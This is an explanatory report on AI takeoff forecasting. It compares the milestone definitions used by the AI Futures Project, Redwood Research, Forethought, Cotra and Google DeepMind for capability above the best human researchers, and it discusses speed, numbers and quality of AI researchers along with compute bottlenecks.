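# Capability Milestones Beyond the Best Human Researchers in AI Takeoff Forecasts

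## Why takeoff forecasts need levels above the best human researcher

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. AI timelines concern how long it will be before that period begins, while takeoff forecasts concern how quickly AI will become far better than any human once it can do the work of the people who build it. That could take months or decades, or it could require its makers to buy much more hardware first.

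Individual forecasters are very unsure how long it will take to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave his own estimate in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP. His median is two years, but he thinks there is about a one in five chance that it takes more than ten.

How quickly AI improves beyond the best human researcher affects how much time people would have to react. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) warns that safeguards that suit one level of AI could quickly become inadequate for the next. It also points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computer hardware, which might not change at all while the AI running on it improved.

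### Hardware, software and the feedback loop

Forecasters divide AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware means the amount of computation, or compute, used to train and run an AI system. Software means nearly everything else, including the system's design, the training algorithm, the data, and the tools and prompts that developers build around the finished model. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 scaled up with more compute, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. Gains from software are harder to see but also large. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Forethought estimates about six months, partly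 because Epoch's figure leaves out improvements that developers add after training.

AI could help design better chips as well as better algorithms. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software because improvements there can speed up further AI research sooner. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip must be manufactured in quantity before anyone can train on it at scale.

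In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, without more hardware. First, researchers find a software improvement, and their company uses it to train a better model on the chips it already has. If that model can do research, it finds the next improvement sooner than the human researchers would have, and its successor may be quicker still.

The acceleration isn't guaranteed, because researchers make the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. On AXRP, Lifland gave the extreme case of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold but would still make very little progress if its own algorithms were already close to the best possible. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. To estimate this, Forethought compared how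 fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software has probably grown faster, which implies accelerating progress in Forethought's economic model.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, and the past is an imperfect guide to a world with fixed hardware, where a vast number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Each new model might also take months to train. Forethought accepts that both bottlenecks would slow progress, but thinks there are plausible ways around them, such as algorithms that let experiments and training runs use less compute.

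### Effective compute

Compute and software both make AI more capable. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combines them into one number, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computation. A year later, it trains another with 200 units and algorithms that are five times as efficient. The second training run has 200 × 5 = 1,000 units of effective compute, ten times as much as the first. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so six OOMs are a factor of a million. In a software intelligence explosion, the company would gain no new chips, so it would need algorithms ten times as efficient to gain the same OOM.

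In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that ordinary AI progress multiplies effective compute by about 15 each year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Converting software progress into an equivalent amount of compute works best when a new algorithm does the same thing as an old one with less compute. It is less reliable when new software can do something that the old software could not have done at any realistic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland draw an analogy to chess, where Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, could study for billions of years and still never play as well as the top programs. If some advances in AI are like that, a multiplier on the old compute understates them, and is likely to do so most for abilities that no earlier system had.

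### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Much of AI research consists of experiments. A team thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, trains a small model, studies the result and decides what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish carrying out experiments, which mostly means writing, running and monitoring code, from selecting them. Selecting them takes research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

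They expect AI to master coding first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. If they are right, there would be a stage at which human scientists with good taste direct large teams of AI coders.

Research taste matters more as AI becomes more capable. A company whose AI could write any program instantly would still have a limited number of chips for experiments, so extra coding ability would soon stop helping much. Better taste gets more out of the same chips. On AXRP, Lifland described a fivefold improvement in taste as getting five times as much value from each unit of compute spent on experiments. He and his colleagues therefore expect, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that improvements in taste would be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. Taste must have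 a limit too, but nobody knows how far above the best humans it is.

### Measuring skill

Forecasters describe how much better one researcher is than another in standard deviations (SDs). An SD measures how widely a group spreads around its average. If test scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and only about one in 44 scores above 130.

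Standard deviations (SDs) above the median can be converted into ranks. In Redwood Research's example of a profession with two million members, the median person ranks 1,000,000th. Someone one SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, two SDs about 50,000th, three SDs 2,700th, and four SDs 63rd. Someone five SDs above it would rank just ahead of everyone in the profession.

On the test, one SD is 15 points at every level, but differences in research output may be multiplicative. If output follows a lognormal distribution, its logarithm follows the bell curve, so each SD multiplies output by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. For example, if the median researcher produces one unit of progress a year and the factor is two, researchers one, two and three SDs above the median produce two, four and eight units, and a researcher one SD below produces half a unit. Under this distribution,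 output never reaches zero, and a few researchers produce far more than the rest.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research skill within a leading AI company follows a distribution of this kind, though they suspect hiring standards cut off the lower end. The assumption is convenient for forecasters because an AI rises by a fixed number of SDs on the human scale whenever its skill grows by a given factor, so they can continue the calculation after the AI has passed the best human.

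### Where the human scale runs out

Up to the level of the best human researcher, an AI's capability can be described by comparing it with people. If someone says that an AI codes as well as the median engineer at a company, or as well as the best, someone else can check by comparing their work. Above the best researcher, there is no human to compare the AI with, a problem Greenblatt's essay raises with the question "What happens when you're already the best?"

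Davidson measures progress toward human-level AI by the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily take over. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot be used to measure progress beyond that point.

Forecasting when AI will reach a capability level requires an estimate of how far away that level is. Davidson calculates takeoff time, roughly, as distance divided by average speed. His takeoff runs from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and his best guess is that this distance is 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If human investment alone added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff would take eight years. When he also lets AI speed up its own development and allows for uncertainty in his inputs, the median falls to about three years. One can dispute these estimates, but the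 calculation is possible because both endpoints are defined. The same calculation can't support a forecast of "superintelligence by 2030" until someone defines superintelligence and estimates how far away it is.

Informal descriptions tend not to define these levels. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel considered what would happen if six years' worth of AI progress, a jump as large as that from GPT-3 to Anthropic's model Mythos, took place within a year of human-level AI. He called the result "definitively and wildly superhuman". He may well be right, but two people could agree with him and still expect very different things, and neither could say when the prediction had come true. When Lifland's interviewer on AXRP asked why his group had expected superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first had to ask which kind the interviewer meant, because the answer depends on the milestone.

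Forecasters have used three units for the distance above the best human:

- Human-only research years count how long a fixed human workforce, with fixed hardware and no help from AI, would need to get from one milestone to the next.
- Standard deviations of human skill express how far an AI stands above a human reference point, on a scale that continues past the best person.
- OOMs of effective compute express how much more compute, or how much more efficient software, it takes to get from one level to another.

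None of these is a length of calendar time. A forecaster still has to estimate how fast AI would cover the distance.

### How forecasts came to include higher milestones

Work on what happens after AI research is fully automated is newer and less extensive than work on when that will happen. Much of it has been qualitative argument with some simple calculations. The AI Futures Project cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as an argument for fast takeoff and Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* as an argument for slow takeoff.

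More detailed models grew out of attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI. Davidson built on it by simulating how partly capable AI would speed up research on software and hardware. He wrote that he focused mostly on the run-up to human-level AI because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin then, and he did not design his model to describe what happens after full automation.

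Davidson offered a shorter argument for the period after human-level AI. He argued that by the time such AI exists, there would be enough copies of it to multiply the labor going into software research more than tenfold. Since software was already doubling about once a year, superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year. He described superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at practically all cognitive tasks, but this description doesn't specify how large a margin is significant. GATE, a later Epoch model that extends Davidson's, can also simulate progress past full automation, but neither Davidson nor Epoch claims to model this part well. Davidson and Houlden have since modeled the software intelligence explosion directly. They mainly measure progress by gains in efficiency and in the equivalent number of parallel workers, rather than by named ability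 levels.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that follows AI development from mid-2025 through an intelligence explosion. The accompanying forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland defines four milestones: the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. The last two are well above the best human researcher. For each gap between milestones, the forecast estimates how many years of research humans alone would need to cross it and how much AI would shorten that time. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a median date of April 2028 for artificial superintelligence, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to after 2100. Defining the milestones let readers see which gap the uncertainty came from, though it did not make the forecast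 precise.

The group replaced the calculation in December 2025 but kept milestones above the human range. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he trusted the new model less on takeoff than on timelines, because the intelligence explosion is so poorly understood and has had so little attention. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, forecasts only when AI will automate research, not how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, because it does not treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

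## How the milestones are defined

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined four milestones in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has five. Each set is a milestone ladder, an ordered list of capability levels. The ladders share several milestone names, but the tests for those milestones differ, so an AI could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher on one ladder and not on the other.

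| Level | AI 2027 (April 2025) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder (SC): codes as well as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | Automated coder (AC): could replace the company's whole coding staff |
| AI research | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): does the whole job of the best researcher, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers | SAR: as good as if every researcher had the best one's research taste; must also be an AC |
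| Far beyond the best AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): above the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers | SIAR: above the best researcher by twice the gap between best and median; must also be an AC |
| Expert level at nearly everything | No milestone | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
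| Far beyond the best humans at nearly everything | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): above the best professional by twice the gap between best and median, at every cognitive task | ASI: above the best humans by twice the gap between best and median, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

### The 2025 tests: 30 times as many, 30 times as fast

To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore need 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 people as good as its top coder.

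Speed here means the time it takes to finish a task, so an agent that writes code 100 times as fast as a person but throws most of it away might not qualify. The agents also need a range of expertise, because they must do equally well against other top coders whose skills complement the best coder's. The test covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR), in the 2025 sense, must meet the same numerical thresholds across the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including coming up with ideas and setting priorities. The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps those thresholds and adds the margin above the best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe ASI as roughly a SAR for every cognitive task, also with a margin. They compare ASI with everyone in a profession, but they compare the AI in the research milestones with the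 staff of one company.

To pass these tests, an AI must be both skilled and cheap enough to run in large numbers. An AI that matched the best researcher in every respect would not be a SAR if it were so expensive that the company could run only 50 copies. A company whose AI passes therefore has an enormous workforce as well as a very good researcher.

As Lifland explained on AXRP in August 2026, the multiples in the 30-fold requirement apply to the humans. An AI is a superhuman coder if the company would be equally happy to have the AI or a workforce made up of 30 copies of each of its coders, with every copy sped up 30-fold. The requirement is easy to misread. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, at first thought the AI would pass if 30 times as many agents, each running 30 times as fast, did as well as the existing human coders, which would be a fairly easy test.

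### The later tests: matching the staff a company has

The automated coder (AC) milestone compares an AI with a company's real coding staff, with no extra copies of the coders and no increase in their speed. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI company that gave it 5 percent of the company's compute and removed all its human coders would progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the test as whether an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

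Both sides of this comparison are hypothetical, since companies use human coders and AI together. Lifland's version also excludes the disruption of engineers suddenly having to work without AI. The comparison is getting harder to make in practice. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds up developers because nobody wanted to work without it.

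Lifland expects human coders to remain useful after an AC exists, even though the company could manage without them. He also thinks an AI that can fully replace coders will probably be much better than humans at most individual coding tasks. This makes sense because a full replacement has to handle even the tasks it is worst at, and it is likely to have passed humans on the others long before.

The later SAR follows the same pattern, but the human comparison group is better than the company's real staff. With 1 percent of the company's compute, the AI must match the research taste of a hypothetical all-human research staff whose members are each as skilled as the company's best human researcher. It must also qualify as an AC, with the usual 5 percent for coding. The coding budget is larger because companies currently put more human labor into coding than into devising and selecting experiments.

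The AI Futures Project describes the new SAR as the old one without the requirements for 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers, and with taste treated separately from coding. At the company with 1,000 researchers, the old definition required the output of 900,000 top researchers, while the new one requires the equivalent of 1,000.

Lifland told AXRP that the group had various reasons for switching to the weaker coding milestone, but he didn't list them. The switch suits the new model, which treats coding and research taste as separate skills and so needs a test for each. However, the group could have kept the 30-fold requirement in both tests.

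The change affects how to read the group's forecasts. In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. In the Q1 2026 update, his median date for an automated coder was mid-2030. The AI Futures Project calls the superhuman coder the somewhat stronger milestone, so he was now giving about the same date for something easier. He presumably expected a superhuman coder later than he had before, though the dates alone could suggest that he hadn't changed his mind. The risk of confusion is greater with SAR, because readers can't tell from the name which test a forecaster has in mind.

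### Testing for general ability

TED-AI is the only milestone with no counterpart in the 2025 ladder. To reach it, an AI must be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States if given the resources of a large technology company in the present day and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any 10 percent of them using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

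The word "any" makes the test harder, because an AI can't pass by doing only the easiest tenth of the jobs. The compute limit is looser than the 5 percent of one company's supply that an AC may use, but there is also far more work to do. Remote jobs represent cognitive work in general, so an AI could pass without being able to repair a pipe or care for a patient in person.

The December 2025 test for ASI uses the same 95 percent of jobs and the same three months, but the AI must do the work far better than the best human. The group says its model converts ability at AI research into general ability only very roughly. So although the tests for TED-AI and ASI are fairly precise, the model's dates for them are less well grounded than its dates for the research milestones.

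The AI Futures Project uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) loosely for this whole range of milestones, but when it plots how its AGI forecasts have changed over time, it means TED-AI.

### Full automation and its thresholds

Other forecasters ask how much a company's progress would slow if its human researchers left. In Redwood Research's essay on effective compute, Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated if removing all but a tiny number of people, perhaps 5 or 10, would slow progress by less than 5 percent after a short adjustment period. He considered requiring the removal of everyone, but worried that this would give strange results. For example, a company might never have automated a minor but essential job because one person could easily do it, and removing that person would stop the work even though AI was doing practically all the research.

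Greenblatt guesses that at about the point of full automation, a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies of an AI at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist. The AI doesn't need to equal the best human, and much of its advantage over the human staff would come from speed and numbers.

Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), uses a looser threshold. Cotra's version of full automation arrives when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. Cotra calls that number pretty arbitrary, and places it on a scale with three named points:

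- Adequacy is the first point at which AI can make any progress at all without people.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which progress would speed up if the people left.

Cotra explains adequacy with farming. A modern farm would probably lose well over 90 percent of its output without its machines, and it would lose all of it without people, because tractors can't run a farm on their own. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. AI could likewise contribute hugely to work that it can't do alone.

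On this scale, the automated coder is parity for coding, since it marks the point at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Cotra's full automation applies to all AI research and lies somewhat beyond parity. Greenblatt's is closer to supremacy, since it allows a loss of only 5 percent, compared with 25 percent for Cotra's.

Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Cotra notes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

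Forethought defines ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") as AI that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. The definition sets no threshold for lost progress and no limit on how slow or expensive the AI may be. Forethought considers the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds to do the useful work a human expert does in one. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the cost to fall quickly afterward, but until it did, ASARA could exist without speeding up research much. An AI that slow or expensive would not qualify as a superhuman coder, because the 2025 test requires it to be fast and cheap.

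### Superintelligence as better than a whole research field

The AI Futures Project compares ASI with the best individual humans. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead defines it as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

Under this definition, ASI is compared with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a group about the size of a whole specialized research field or a large corporation. ASI must reliably do better than such a group in a tenth of the time or less.

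The imaginary experts have only the technology and knowledge that existed in 2010. Genewein and colleagues add this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for AI would keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever outperform humans. With 2010 technology, they couldn't do this in ten years. The AI Futures Project deals with the same difficulty by placing its AI in the present day and, for the AC, comparing it with coders who have no AI.

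It isn't clear which kind of ASI is harder to achieve. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A large, well-organized group of AIs, each no better than the best human expert, might outperform the human experts and count as ASI under their definition, but it would fail the AI Futures Project's test, which requires a higher quality of work. But an AI far better than any individual might be too expensive to run in large numbers, and might not replace ten years of work by a whole field.

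Genewein and colleagues also considered but rejected a stricter definition, under which an AI would be superintelligent once adding a large group of humans made virtually no difference to its performance. Cotra's supremacy is similar but requires humans to be a hindrance. One reason for the rejection was that the definition could set the bar much higher, because people working with AI might keep adding something long after the AI had passed any group of humans working alone. The other was that it encourages the mistaken conclusion that people would no longer matter, when they would still be needed to direct such a system toward results they find worthwhile.

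Genewein and colleagues also use "AGI" differently than the AI Futures Project does. Their AGI performs most cognitive tasks about as well as the median human. They place AI at the level of human experts, which is roughly the level of TED-AI, between AGI and ASI. A forecast of the time "from AGI to ASI" therefore covers more progress if it starts from their AGI than if it starts from TED-AI.

Cotra's highest milestone, supremacy in AI production, extends beyond cognitive work to the chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Cotra thinks AI at that level would outdo humans at practically any physical task whose success an outsider could check.

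### One system, many verdicts

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, who also write all its code, and that it builds an AI with these properties:

- With 5 percent of its compute, the company can run 2,000 copies. Each codes as well as the company's best coder and works 10 times as fast, and together they cover every specialty.
- The AI's research taste equals that of the company's best researcher. With 1 percent of its compute, the company can run 400 copies for this work, also at 10 times human speed.
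- It can do any remote research job at any leading AI company.
- If all but ten of the human researchers left, progress would slow by 8 percent, because some of them still have good ideas that the AI misses. If the last ten left too, progress would slow by 15 percent.
- After three months of preparation, it could do 70 percent of US remote jobs as well as top experts do, but it is unreliable at the rest.

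| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SC | Fails | Needs 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed |
| AC | Passes | Does the work of 20,000 top coders, and the company has 1,000 |
| SAR, April 2025 | Fails | Needs 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed |
| SAR, December 2025 | Passes | Has the best researcher's taste, does the work of 4,000 researchers, and is an AC |
| SIAR, either version | Fails | Only equals the best researcher |
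| ASARA | Passes | Can do any remote research job |
| Full automation, Greenblatt | Fails | Progress slows by 8 percent, and the limit is 5 |
| Full automation, Cotra | Passes | Progress slows by 15 percent, and the limit is 25 |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Passes | Exceeds the median human at most cognitive work |
| TED-AI | Fails | Can do 70 percent of remote jobs, not 95 |
| ASI, any version | Fails | Is unreliable at 30 percent of remote jobs |

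This AI is a superhuman AI researcher by the December 2025 test but not by the April 2025 test. It would pass the April test if the company could run 15 times as many copies, each working three times as fast, even if the AI's judgment didn't improve.

A SAR also need not amount to full automation. The AI Futures Project describes its later SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, but the test only requires the AI to do as well as an improved human staff would. An AI can do that while people still contribute something. In this example, the company would lose 15 percent of its speed if its human researchers left.

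### Why the milestones might not arrive in order

On the 2025 ladder, the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher can arrive together. The coder can't arrive later, because coding is part of AI research. But the first superhuman coder will have some research taste, and if coding is the last of the necessary skills that AI masters, it will already be a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15 percent chance.

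One of their reasons was that people have been bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Another was that the two jobs might be similar enough for an AI trained on coding to pick up research too. They suggested that great engineers and great scientists may differ mainly in what they know and understand, and that both rely on the same ability to make plans and notice when they are stuck. If so, an AI that had learned to work like a great engineer would mostly need more knowledge. They still thought it much more likely that getting from one milestone to the next would take some further work.

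The three research milestones in the later ladder have a fixed order, though they too could coincide. Every SAR must be an AC, and every SIAR has better taste than a SAR needs. TED-AI has no fixed place in the order, because its test doesn't require an AI to be far better than the best AI researcher, and the SIAR test doesn't require an AI to do other jobs. TED-AI would come before SIAR if broad progress led to an AI that equaled top experts in nearly every profession but was only slightly better than the best AI researcher. SIAR would come first if a company trained its AI mainly for AI research and the AI far surpassed every human researcher while remaining mediocre at law or accounting.

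The three months of preparation in the TED-AI test complicate the second case. The AI Futures Project doesn't specify whether the AI may spend that time on AI research. If it may, a SIAR with little knowledge of law or accounting could use the time to train a more general successor that could do the jobs. Which milestone comes first could depend on whether that counts as passing.

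## Surpassing human researchers in speed, in number and in quality

AI could surpass human researchers by working faster, working in greater numbers or doing better work. The milestones combine these advantages differently, so an AI can pass the December 2025 test for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) but fail the April 2025 test.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these three advantages speed, collective and quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

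### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on Bostrom's book. Bostrom's simplest example is a computer emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to fall. Waiting for experiments would be a serious problem for such a researcher, because a week-long training run would seem to last about 190 years.

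The EA Forum summarizes Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system is best at work that its members can split up and do in parallel. Corporations are the closest existing example, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom gave different grounds for excluding companies and the scientific community, namely that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

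The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the remaining form as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom compares this gap in intelligence to the one between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even with more time or more chimpanzees to help.

Bostrom thinks the forms of superintelligence differ in what he calls direct reach, because each is better than the others at some tasks. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because each could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large, fast workforce of human-level researchers might invent a smarter AI. Equal indirect reach is of limited use in takeoff forecasts, which are largely about how long that step would take.

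Speed is usually a better substitute for numbers than numbers are for speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A group must also divide the work and communicate. Its main advantage is that its members may know different things and try different approaches, though one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

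### Which forms the milestones require

The 2025 SAR combines 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers with the quality of the best human researcher. Thirty is much less than the 10,000 in Bostrom's example, so it is debatable whether a SAR is "much faster" than a human. The 2025 superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has the same speed and numbers but higher quality, measured by the gap between top and median researchers.

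The later ladder drops the 30-fold requirements, so an automated coder can replace the coding staff with many slow copies or a few fast ones, as long as they fit within the compute budget. The SIAR on this ladder could in principle think no faster than a human, because better research taste distinguishes it from a SAR.

### How many copies, and how fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many AI researchers the leading company in their scenario could run. They assumed that the company would have computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027 and would use 5 percent of it to run them. They guessed that this would support 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

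Kokotajlo and Lifland treated those copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents completing tasks at 30 times the pace of the best humans. Four copies therefore count as one agent, and the whole workforce does as much work as 1.5 million top researchers at normal speed. The conversion is uncertain because tokens per second measure how fast an AI writes, which may have little to do with how fast it finishes a research project. They also thought specialized chips might run fewer copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

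Greenblatt's 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed would do as much work as a million researchers. In Redwood Research's essay, he multiplied four factors to get the speed:

- 3 for working all hours without getting tired
- 5 for direct speed
- 2 for better coordination
- 2 for varying how much compute the AI uses and handing some work to a cheaper, faster model

The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounded down to 50, partly out of concern that it was too high. Only the factor of 5 comes from working faster. Much of the rest comes from longer hours and better organization, so an instance "at 50 times speed" would not necessarily solve a single hard problem in a fiftieth of the time.

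The two totals, 1.5 million and 1 million, are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Both are based on guesses, and the totals may not be independent, since Greenblatt thanks Lifland for comments on the essay.

However many copies a company starts with, the number could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a company with 20,000 copies could run 80,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after on the same budget, even if the AI got no smarter. The company would have fewer copies if more advanced AI needed more compute per copy, or if some of the savings went toward making the AI faster or better.

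### Why a thousand copies don't bring a thousand times the progress

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is almost worthless. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

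Copies of one AI may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work, and they may also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins with the same biases might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that lost diversity would multiply the pace of research by about 0.3 to 0.95, which they call a wild guess. The problem may be temporary, since developers could train copies to think differently from one another. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more diverse than human ones.

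Some steps also have to happen in order. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and then try again. AI training has the same problem, since many of its computations need the results of earlier ones.

Finally, the researchers share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. If a company's researchers all worked 30 times as fast, they would have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Using informal polls of researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22 percent of normal, so a 30-fold gain in speed would make progress about 7 times as fast. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would add only another factor of 3, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5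 to 6. Together, 900 times as much labor would speed up progress about 21-fold. They then adjust for the AI's quality and lack of diversity to reach their estimate of 25 for a SAR.

The AI Futures Model puts a similar penalty on parallel coding. It raises the amount of coding labor to a power of about 0.5, which is roughly the same as taking the square root. A thousand times as many coders are then worth as much as the original coders working about 32 times as fast. Suppose a company with 1,000 human coders gets AI that can do the work of a million. The value of that AI depends heavily on how the labor is divided between copies and speed:

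| AI workforce | Increase in numbers | Value of the larger numbers | Increase in speed | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 copies at human speed | 1,000 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 20 | 4.5 | 50 | 224 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Steeply diminishing returns from adding more copies are a reason to run fewer, faster ones where the hardware allows it. These gains apply only to coding, and the limited supply of chips would reduce their effect on overall progress.

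Economists often represent that limit with a formula in which neither labor nor compute can fully replace the other. If the two have equal weight and compute stays fixed at 1, the pace of progress is

pace = (½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is the amount of labor relative to today and ρ (rho) is a negative number that measures how badly labor substitutes for compute. If ρ is −0.2, a thousand times as much labor speeds up progress about 10-fold, and a million times as much speeds it up 24-fold. Even unlimited labor would bring only a 32-fold speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for the same value of ρ, and notes that it would apply even to an unlimited supply of godlike AIs.

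That last implication is hard to accept, and it comes from counting a better researcher simply as more labor. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste instead lets researchers get more out of each experiment. If that is right, fixed compute limits a company's gains from more copies much more than its gains from better ones.

### A ceiling on how many researchers can work at once

Under a square-root penalty, each doubling of the workforce makes it 1.4 times as effective, whether it starts with a hundred copies or a hundred million. In a report Epoch published on July 29, 2026, Trammell argues that this is implausible and that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at any given time. The limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's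 agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

In Trammell's model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If a company's tools can coordinate 100,000 researchers, a million will do no better until the tools improve. Improving the tools is itself a research problem. What happens after AI research is automated depends on how quickly they improve:

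- If parallelization technology keeps up with the growing research input, the standard models' conclusion survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

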